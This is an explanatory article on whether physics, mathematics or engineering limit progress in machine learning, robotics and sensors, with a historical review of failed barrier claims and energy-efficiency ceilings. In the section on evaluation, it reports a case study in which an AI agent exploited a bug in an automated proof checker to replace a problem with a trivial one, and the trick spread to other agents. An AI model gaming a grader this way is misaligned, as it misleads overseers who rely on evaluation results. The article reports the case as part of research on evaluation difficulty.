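# Are there known technical barriers to further progress in machine learning, robotics and sensors?

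## What does it mean to say that no technical barrier is known?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs pick up abilities from examples or trial and error, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Robotics builds machines that act in the physical world. Sensors turn light, heat, pressure or motion into signals a computer can use. Researchers in these fields, and people who write about them, often say that no technical barrier to further progress is known. Some critics disagree. For example, the panel of AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, thinks that scaling (building larger models with more data and more computing) is reaching limits. Other critics accept the claim but say that little follows from it about the future.

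The claim that no technical barrier is known is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener made a version of it that covers thinking machines, robots and sensors together. In *Cybernetics*, he described the fast computing machine as in principle a central nervous system for automatic control. Photoelectric cells and thermometers could serve as its sense organs, motors could carry out its decisions, and strain gauges could report back what the motors had done. Wiener wrote that engineers could already use such parts to build "artificial machines of almost any degree of elaborateness of performance". He thought the automatic factory now depended only on people's willingness to make a large engineering effort, comparable to the one that went into radar during the Second World War.

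### Models, robots and sensor networks

Most of the current argument about machine learning concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers set in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a computer feeds the model text from an enormous collection, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The computer then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the piece that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Over trillions of pieces, the model becomes good at predicting text and learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Engineers score this stage by the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. The loss is an average over text the model has not seen before, and it is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the pieces that actually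 come next.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers towards whatever scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. The stages after pretraining used to be minor, but over the past year they have begun to match or overtake pretraining in the computing they use, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind. Developers then freeze the numbers, but a finished model can still do better on a hard question by using more computing, for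 instance to write out intermediate steps.

A robot needs sensors, control, actuators and power. Its sensors measure the surroundings and the robot's own body. Control is the program, now often a trained model, that computes the next movement. Actuators, usually electric motors, move the robot, and a battery or a cable supplies the energy. These parts work in a loop, so a robot hand closing on a cup moves a little, measures the pressure and corrects its grip many times a second. A better program helps little if the hand cannot detect the cup slipping.

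A sensor network consists of many small devices, each with a sensor, a modest processor, a radio and a small power supply. The devices pass their readings to one another or to a base station. A farmer might use a network to track soil moisture across a field, and an engineer might use one to monitor strain in a bridge. Energy use matters because every radio message drains the battery, and replacing thousands of batteries by hand is a lot of work.

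### Barriers, bottlenecks, diminishing returns and brakes

Progress in machine learning, robotics or sensors can slow for different reasons, and arguments about barriers often fail to distinguish them. A technical barrier is a fact of physics, mathematics or engineering that would stop progress on a stated measure, however much money and effort people spent. For example, the speed of light is a barrier if the measure is how quickly a signal crosses the Atlantic.

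A bottleneck limits only the speed of progress. It is the scarcest input at a given time, and it stops being the bottleneck once people find more of it or replace it. For example, a laboratory might be able to write the code for ten experiments a week and have enough computers to run twelve. If new tools let it write the code for forty, it will finish only twelve, a gain of one fifth, because computers are now the bottleneck. To run all forty, it would have to buy more computers, which would take money and time but is physically possible.

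With diminishing returns, each further unit of input brings less improvement than the one before. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing adds ten points to a model's score. A model that starts with one unit of computing then needs 10 units to gain its first ten points, 100 to gain the next ten and 1,000 to gain ten more. Further gains are still possible with enough computing, and if computing grows tenfold every year, the score rises steadily by ten points a year despite the diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) has recently grown at about that rate. They multiply the yearly growth in computing per dollar (about 1.5 times), spending on hardware (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times), which gives a little over 11. How long the inputs can keep growing like this depends on bottlenecks.

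People can also slow progress deliberately. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies adopt what Kaplan describes as "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would commit not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour to an agreed standard. A law or voluntary delay of this kind would appear as a plateau on a chart of progress, even though the engineering had not become harder.

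Writers have long separated technical obstacles from political ones. Time's *Science*, a magazine report on Wiener's ideas, placed wholly automatic factories just ahead "technologically (if not politically)". *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems might come to matter morally, adds economic obstacles. It lists a shortage of data or some other technical roadblock, economic resistance to rising cost, and political resistance as things that could stall AI. Cost is hard to classify. Investors may stop paying because diminishing returns no longer justify the expense, but stopping is still their decision, and a cheaper method or a richer investor could reverse it.

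### Progress on which measure?

The definition of a barrier contains the words "on a stated measure", and they carry a lot of weight. In the same article Kaplan argued that pretraining loss alone is a poor gauge of what models can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news item on the article, gives Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
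|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), AECI combines many benchmarks into a single score. From GPT-4o to o3, loss barely changed, but the AECI score rose by 22 points. Loss is measured on the pretrained model, so it doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes later. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

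Robots and sensors raise the same problem, because a machine can hit a barrier on one measure while it improves on another. A robot arm may stop getting faster but drop fewer and fewer objects. A sensor may reach its noise floor, the level of random fluctuation below which it cannot detect a signal, and keep getting smaller and cheaper.

### Four grounds for the claim

A claim that no barrier is known depends on what the person making it knows, and Wiener was unusually open about the limits of his knowledge. People who wear a jointed artificial leg cannot properly sense the position of its knee and ankle, which makes them unsteady on rough ground. Wiener saw no "insuperable difficulty" in fitting the joints and the sole with gauges that would send signals to the wearer's skin, but he added that he did not know whether somebody had already tried this and found it impracticable. Later writers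 seldom acknowledge such gaps in their knowledge, but they do give reasons for saying that no barrier is known, and these reasons fall into four kinds.

The human brain learns, reasons and steers a body, and it consists of ordinary matter, so physics evidently permits a thing with those abilities. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated that the brain has about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each performing about ten operations a second. This gives an upper bound of around 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second for the whole brain. Optimists have compared figures like this with the growth of computer power and concluded that machines will match the brain and that nothing, in theory or in practice, will prevent it.

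Others extrapolate from past trends. In *The Senses Have no Future* (1997), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a robot with human abilities would need 10<sup>13</sup> instructions per second (10 million MIPS). He extended the historical growth of computer power and predicted that personal computers would reach that speed by 2030. Human-like robots would follow soon after, once the industry had spent a few years getting its software into shape. People who argue this way don't have to examine particular obstacles, because they assume engineers will overcome them as they overcame earlier ones.

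Testimony from inside AI laboratories is another ground for saying that no technical barrier is known. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks of 2026 studying research at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

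The most laborious approach is to list every proposed obstacle and check whether any would halt progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes this approach, and it supports only a careful form of the claim. Genewein and colleagues identify no obstacle that they can show will halt progress. They also see some theoretical reason, which they call incomplete, to think that current methods could go well beyond human ability without meeting a fundamental block. But they leave open whether any obstacle will halt progress. They write that each one on their list might cause a plateau of several years or more, or might only slow progress, and that it is hard to tell which at present.

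### The inventory in *From AGI to ASI*

The list deserves attention because its compilers think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least where many systems work together. They describe seven frictions on the path from AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which they mean roughly median human ability at most cognitive tasks) to ASI (artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything), and pair each friction with whatever might offset it. They leave robotics aside and list separately the limits that physics and logic place on any machine.

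Two of the frictions concern inputs. The first is data. Models are growing faster than the world's supply of new text worth training on, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that good text will run out within the decade. Models that train naively on their own output stop improving or even get worse. But a model can use extra computing to improve its answers and then learn from the improved versions, and simulations can generate fresh experience. If such sources keep pace, Genewein and colleagues expect data to be only a friction. The second input is resources in general: investment, chips, energy and building sites. These could become a major bottleneck if progress relies on scale alone, but only a marginal one if most of it comes from better algorithms.

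Another possible barrier is the method itself. Large pretrained networks may never amount to AGI, even with all the later stages added. The report lists some candidate defects, including made-up answers, weak handling of uncertainty, and openness to hostile instructions hidden in a text. All of these have eased somewhat in newer models, so it is unclear whether any of them is fundamental. Co-author Alexander Lerchner has formulated a related worry, called the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mainly from concepts that humans have already formed. The report describes it as highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's, but only on what people knew before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis, and a limited one, since it might hold any single model near the human level but still allow large groups of models to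 go further.

Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. The report cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that sustaining Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The report argues that if AI systems could do the research, a little over a year of growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many of them at the same cost. It tends to treat the rising difficulty of research as a minor obstacle, but acknowledges that artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

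They are more worried about evaluation. Training needs a score to improve, and no one yet knows how to score general ability above the human level quickly and without loopholes. In one case study they describe, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some other agents protested and organised a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats.

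The last entry is deliberate slowdown, through regulation or in response to accidents and public anger. The authors expect economic and military competition to work against it. They count a slowdown among the bottlenecks because it could delay AI as surely as a shortage of chips, but it could happen even while further progress remained technically possible.

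## How have earlier claims about barriers turned out?

People have made claims about the limits of thinking machines since the 1950s. Many are now old enough to check, and their record is poor. Some were forecasts that machines would gain a certain ability by a certain year, which implied that few barriers remained. These mostly came true decades late or only in part. Other claims named an obstacle and suggested that it would last. These obstacles were mostly real, but they blocked particular methods, and researchers found other methods.

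### Simon's forecasts

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a 1957 lecture by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon wrote the lecture with his colleague Allen Newell. He predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. His evidence was a handful of programs. One found proofs of theorems, one could tell the letter O from the letter A, and one played a fair game of checkers. Simon warned the audience that there were still very few successful examples.

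In 1967 no computer was close to the chess title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Simon later remarked that the forecast had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry. Computers began to discover and prove important theorems only in the 2020s. The forecasts about music and psychology are too vague to judge.

Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". No machine came close to that by 1985, and much manual work is still beyond robots in late 2026.

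One possible reason the dates were so far out is that some researchers expected to find out fairly quickly how people think and then program a machine to do the same, as Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests in a review of early AI forecasts. Computing power was also short. Deep Blue ran on hardware many doublings faster than anything Simon had. Neither problem was a barrier, since nothing in physics or mathematics ruled out a chess champion in 1967. Simon never conceded much. In a 1998 email to the computer scientist William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again.

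### Driverless cars

The driverless-car forecasts of the 2010s rested on better evidence, because the cars already existed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a professor emeritus at MIT, saw a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a Google prototype on a Californian highway. In December 2015 Elon Musk of Tesla told *Fortune* that complete autonomy was about two years away. In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years.

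At the end of 2017 Tesla was selling driver assistance that needed an attentive human. In 2021 Ford had no driverless car on the road, and Lyft sold its self-driving division. Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying passengers without a driver that year, but only in suburbs of Phoenix. Cruise, owned by General Motors, later opened a regular service in San Francisco. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated".

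That verdict also came too early. Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and Brooks expects it to succeed, as he writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). By the second half of 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, according to Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. Zoox, owned by Amazon, runs a much smaller service. The taxis still depend on people. Remote staff answer queries from the cars and can send them commands such as "turn left", and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. Waymo also pulled its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

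A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 exposed this dependence. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a human to confirm. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that confirmation requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Stationary taxis blocked intersections. Waymo responded by changing the software so that cars would ask less often.

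### Perceptrons and the XOR problem

Claims that a barrier exists can be much more exact, and the most famous one in machine learning came with proofs. A perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s, answers yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) set out to find which questions such a machine could never answer correctly, even with unlimited training.

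The smallest example is exclusive-or (XOR). The machine has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output yes when exactly one of them is 1. Its weights are *a* and *b*, and its threshold is *t*.

- With both inputs at 0 the total is 0, and the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0.
- With only the first input on, the answer must be yes, so *a* is greater than *t*. With only the second on, *b* is greater than *t*.
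- Therefore *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. But with both inputs on the answer must be no, so *a* + *b* cannot exceed *t*.

The last two lines contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. A machine that only adds evidence cannot count two pieces of evidence for an answer when they appear separately and against it when they appear together.

Minsky and Papert cared more about pictures, and one of their proofs uses the same arithmetic. Suppose that each piece of evidence comes from a small patch of a drawing, and the machine must determine whether the drawing is all in one piece. They take a long figure in two pieces. Redrawing either end connects the pieces, but redrawing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces again. Each change on its own must push the total over the threshold. No patch covers both ends, so the two changes together push the total higher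 still, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Larger patches help, but the patches and weights needed can be very large. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) works through Minsky and Papert's theorem on parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on. At least one piece of evidence must depend on every input, and for 100 inputs some weight must be at least 2<sup>99</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>, if the machine is to decide by a margin of 1.

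One extra unit between the inputs and the output (a "hidden" unit) is enough to solve XOR. In the network described in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), the hidden unit has a weight of +1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of +1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5.

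| Inputs | Total at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Total at output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

Minsky and Papert knew that a network with enough hidden units can represent any mapping from inputs to outputs. The open problem was how to find the weights by training. A single trained layer could use a simple rule that was guaranteed to succeed, which compared the layer's answer with the right one and shifted each weight accordingly. This rule could not train hidden units because the training data does not include the right answers for them. Calculus could not help either as long as the units switched abruptly from 0 to 1, because a tiny change in a weight would usually leave the output unchanged.

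Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the abrupt switch with a smooth curve, so that every small change in a weight has a small, calculable effect on the error. They then calculated an error signal for each unit, working backwards from the output. An output unit's error signal is the difference between the target and its actual output, multiplied by the slope of its curve. For a hidden unit, they multiplied the error signal of each unit it feeds by the connecting weight, added up the results, and multiplied the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve. Each weight then changes in proportion to the receiving unit's error signal multiplied by the sending unit's activity. Developers still use this method, called backpropagation, to train language models. It wasn't guaranteed to find good weights, because it could get stuck in a solution that no small change improves, but this hardly ever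 mattered in the experiments.

Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems about perceptrons still hold, but they were wrong to guess that extending the analysis to many layers would be "sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. They also wrote that making such systems larger and running them longer usually helped little. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, argued that readers had taken the book to prove far more than it did. He was still unimpressed by the new networks, one of which needed 2,232 training repetitions to learn XOR, and thought people were seriously exaggerating their power. But he also recalled that he and Minsky, who knew perceptrons as well as anyone, sometimes took years to prove an intuition about them or discover that it was flawed.

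### The combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill spent two months studying AI for Britain's Science Research Council. In his survey, published in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he found disappointment nearly everywhere. He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, which is the very rapid growth in the number of ways to combine things as the number of things increases.

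Lighthill thought that in theorem proving, the number of possible sequences of moves grows so fast with their length that it quickly cancels out any gain in computer power. Suppose a program looking for a proof has ten possible moves at each step. A computer that checks a billion sequences a second would take ten seconds to check all 10 billion ten-step sequences, but about 3,000 years to check all 10<sup>20</sup> twenty-step sequences. A computer a thousand times faster would extend the ten-second search by just three steps.

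John McCarthy, another founder of the field, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to cut down the search. Chess programs already used a method called alpha-beta search, which several people, including Simon and McCarthy, had invented independently. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it stops examining other replies to that move. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking ahead ten moves (five by each side) means examining about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> sequences. If the moves are examined in the best order, alpha-beta reaches the same conclusion after about 10<sup>8</sup>. Deep Blue combined alpha-beta with special chips that examined some 200 million positions a second. McCarthy misjudged the obstacle too, because he had expected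 master-level chess to need something more like human pattern recognition.

This approach did not work well in Go, which has about 250 possible moves in a typical position. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. One network picked out the few moves worth considering. To judge a position, the program combined another network's estimate of who was winning with the result of a quick trial game played to the end, so it did not have to search every continuation. The number of continuations still grows as explosively as it did in 1973, but programs have learned which ones to skip.

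Several of Lighthill's judgments have proved wrong. He considered handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" and money spent on recognising ordinary speech wholly wasted, and he expected little from machine translation. Phones now do all three. He also saw negligible hope of robots matching human hand-eye coordination, and that judgment has held up much better. The report led British funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade, so belief in a barrier itself slowed the work.

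### Dreyfus on skill

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption behind most AI of the time, that intelligence consists of following rules. A learner driver may follow a rule such as "change gear at ten miles an hour", but an experienced driver changes gear by the feel of the car and the road, and usually cannot state a rule that would reproduce what he does. Dreyfus argued that adding more rules does not help, because every rule has exceptions. Recognising an exception takes a sense of what matters in the situation, and if that sense also consisted of rules, those rules would have exceptions too.

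Dreyfus's critics welcomed his loss to a chess program in 1967, but chess has fixed rules and was never central to his argument. The better test came in the 1980s, when companies built "expert systems" from thousands of rules taken from interviews with specialists. These systems worked in narrow fields but failed on cases their builders had not foreseen, much as Dreyfus had predicted. Lighthill had similarly observed that programs succeeded only where people had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem.

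Neural networks got past this obstacle without refuting Dreyfus. The training procedure adjusts millions of weights until the network gets the examples right, so nobody has to write down rules for recognising a face. The resulting skill is about as hard to put into words as a driver's. McCarthy had reported that most AI researchers thought they must work out how to represent knowledge before machines could acquire it for themselves, but machines learned before researchers had solved that problem. Dreyfus accepted in the 1992 edition of his book that networks escaped his original objection, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do.

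### The end of Dennard scaling

Around 2005 chipmakers ran into a physical limit. For three decades they had relied on a method of shrinking transistors that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. A transistor uses power roughly in proportion to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), times the square of the voltage, times the number of switches per second. When every dimension and the voltage shrink to 0.7 of their former values, the capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half what it was, and it takes up half the area. The same chip can therefore hold twice as many transistors, and run them faster, without getting hotter.

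The recipe depends on the voltage falling, and by about 2005 it could hardly fall any further, because transistors that turn on at a lower voltage leak more current when they are off. The leakage rises roughly tenfold each time the turn-on voltage drops by a tenth of a volt or less. Better manufacturing cannot remove this leakage, because it comes from heat giving some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier inside the transistor. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks, the power per transistor also stays about the same, at 0.7 × 1 × 1.4. Twice as many transistors in the same area then give off twice the heat, and after four such steps they give off sixteen times as much.

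Measured by clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second), the barrier held. Clock speeds rose more than 200-fold in the two decades before 2005, from 16 megahertz to nearly 4 gigahertz, but only by about half in the following two decades.

Chipmakers got around this barrier by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Suppose a core can run at 0.8 of its former speed on 0.8 of its former voltage. Two such cores do 1.6 times the work of the original core and use 2 × 0.8³, or about 1.02, times the power. But the work must divide into parts that can run at the same time. Many programs don't divide well, but neural networks do, because they consist mostly of long lists of multiplications that don't depend on one another. Graphics chips, which have thousands of small arithmetic units for drawing video games, turned out to suit them. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever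 and Geoffrey Hinton used two of these chips to train the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom.

The physicist Michio Kaku therefore had good reason in 2011 to put the slowing of Moore's law first in a list of six roadblocks to superhuman AI. *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks* (Cannon, 2011) quotes the list from Kaku's *Physics of the Future* and disputes each item. Kaku thought that advances in computing would begin to slow and "might even stop around 2020-2025". Transistors have been shrinking more slowly, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar still doubles about every 20 months. Cannon expected the trend to last for decades and has so far been more accurate, although he gave little reason beyond the fact that it had lasted until then.

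Kaku's other entries had less to do with hardware. He warned that a machine as fast as the brain, at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, would still lack the right software. He was right about that. Japan's K computer passed this speed later in 2011 without showing any general intelligence. He also thought that reverse-engineering the brain might take until late in the century. It may take that long, but developers have built language models without it.

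### Brooks's scorecard

Unlike most forecasters, Brooks reviews his own predictions every year. On January 1, 2018, when people were saying that truck drivers' jobs were about to vanish, he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. In most, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and in some he added a year by which it should have happened. In January 2026, he concluded that the forecasts had held up pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic".

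In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He already counts this as correct, because Waymo will be in perhaps ten of them by the end of 2026. He also predicted that before 2028 no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He reports that nobody has yet reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. He was too optimistic in expecting governments to pay for the basic research. He had expected some city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, but now doubts it.

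Some of Brooks's other scores for his own predictions are more generous than they look. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as proving him correct, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But language models are deep learning, as his own account of how they work makes clear. He also forecast that no taxi service would offer driverless rides between arbitrary points in a major city before 2032. He keeps this forecast open despite Waymo's rides across San Francisco because humans help the cars remotely, though he agreed to count such services for the 50-city forecast. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be imminent, but two years later he was describing training runs that cost billions of dollars.

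A "no earlier than" forecast also has a built-in advantage, because it isn't wrong if the event happens later than the date given. Brooks now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them "not wrong" when those years arrive. The scorecard does support his view that a working demonstration is a poor guide to when a technology will be widely used. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory technology, that software then often needs another twenty to spread, and that hardware takes longer. These estimates are about bottlenecks, and Brooks seldom says that something is impossible.

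### The record and its bias

| Claim | Date | Kind of barrier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: a computer will be chess champion within ten years | 1957 | None | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon: machines will do any human work within twenty years | 1965 | None | False in 1985; still false in 2026 |
| Musk, Ford, Lyft: driverless cars by 2017 to 2021 | 2015–2016 | None | Taxis in some cities by 2026, with remote human help |
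| Dreyfus: rules cannot capture skill | 1965–1972 | Limit of one method | Held for hand-written rules; networks learn from examples |
| Minsky and Papert: a perceptron cannot compute certain functions | 1969 | Mathematical, for one design | Theorems stand; backpropagation trains hidden layers |
| Lighthill: the combinatorial explosion defeats general methods | 1973 | Mathematical, for exhaustive search | Explosion remains; pruning and learned guidance avoid most of it |
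| End of Dennard scaling | about 2005 | Physical | Clock speeds stalled; parallel chips kept computing growing |
| Kaku: computing slows or stops by 2020–2025 | 2011 | Physical | Transistors shrink more slowly; computing per dollar still grows |
| Brooks: "no earlier than" dates for cars and robots | 2018 | Mostly bottlenecks | Mostly right, with some generous scoring |

These cases are a biased sample. People remember Simon and Lighthill because they were eminent and largely wrong, and tend to forget cautious forecasts that came true. Also, a claim that an obstacle will hold is refuted when somebody gets past it, but is never finally confirmed. Obstacles that still hold are therefore listed as open problems and left out of the history, as Lighthill's doubts about robot hands nearly have been. Any list of settled cases will contain too many barriers that fell, so the share of fallen barriers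 in this table is a poor estimate of the chance that the next one will fall.

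## Do physics and mathematics set a ceiling, and how near is it?

The end of Dennard scaling limited one way of improving transistors, but chipmakers found other ways to add computing power. Other limits apply to every possible design. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and mathematicians have proved that no program can perform certain tasks. The practical importance of these limits depends on how far away they are and whether they restrict anything people want machines to do.

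### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out how much heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit, which means setting a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1.

- Before the erasure the cell may be in either of two states. A system with *W* equally likely states has an entropy of *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin). The cell's entropy is therefore *k* ln 2.
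- Afterwards only one state is possible, so the entropy is *k* ln 1, which is zero.
- By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least *k* ln 2.
- Surroundings at temperature *T* gain that much entropy by absorbing *kT* ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Cooling the computer would save nothing overall, because refrigeration would use at least as much energy as it saved.

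Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, draws 700 watts and performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers at its peak (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). That is 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation, or about 250 million times that limit.

But a single operation erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch each time. The count grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplication takes about 480 switches. A bit stored with the bare minimum of energy would also be unreliable, because random heat would often flip it, so they allow 10 to 100 times as much energy per switch. The gap shrinks with each of these corrections:

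| What the minimum includes | Minimum per 16-bit operation (joules) | H100's use, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 250 million |
| 480 switches, each erasing one bit | 1.4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 500,000 |
| The same switches, made reliable | 1.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| Wires and control circuits as well | 3.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | about 200 |

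### How much further conventional chips can improve

The last row of the table is Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the practical ceiling, and it depends heavily on how much energy wires use. A chip must charge a wire to send a signal along it, and this probably now takes more energy than switching the transistors. The energy is the wire's capacitance per metre multiplied by its length, the number of wires and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, but engineers can shorten the wires by making transistors smaller, and they can lower the voltage from today's 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but it would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues consider 0.1 volts a more realistic minimum.

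They gave each uncertain quantity a plausible range, drew random values from those ranges many times, and calculated the efficiency each time. Their central estimate was that conventional chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, with one standard deviation either way running from about 40 times to about 1,000.

Chipmakers have used only a little of this room. Nvidia rates the B200, which followed the H100 in 2024, at about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 1,000 watts. It is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which leaves room for a further improvement of about 130 times. Ho and colleagues cite a trend of graphics chips doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years. At that pace, the full 207-fold improvement over the H100 would take about 21 years, and chips would reach the ceiling in the mid-2040s.

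Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only digital chips that keep memory and processor separate and turn the energy of each switching operation into heat. It leaves out "reversible" computers, which keep enough information to run every step backwards. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a reversible computer could in principle use less energy than the limit, but chipmakers would have to redesign their circuits substantially to build one.

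A ceiling on efficiency also doesn't cap total computing, since a company can buy more chips if there is enough electricity to run them. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity to run it cost about $3,000. If chips became much cheaper, electricity would make up most of the cost, and the efficiency ceiling would set a minimum price for each operation.

### The brain as proof that general intelligence is possible

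The human brain shows that physics permits general intelligence, and it runs on about 20 watts. Merkle estimates that it performs at most 10<sup>16</sup> synaptic operations a second, or 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> per joule. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could reach at most 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about nine times as many. This comparison equates one synaptic operation with one 4-bit operation, which may be badly wrong. If it is even roughly right, the energy limit leaves room for machines with the brain's abilities.

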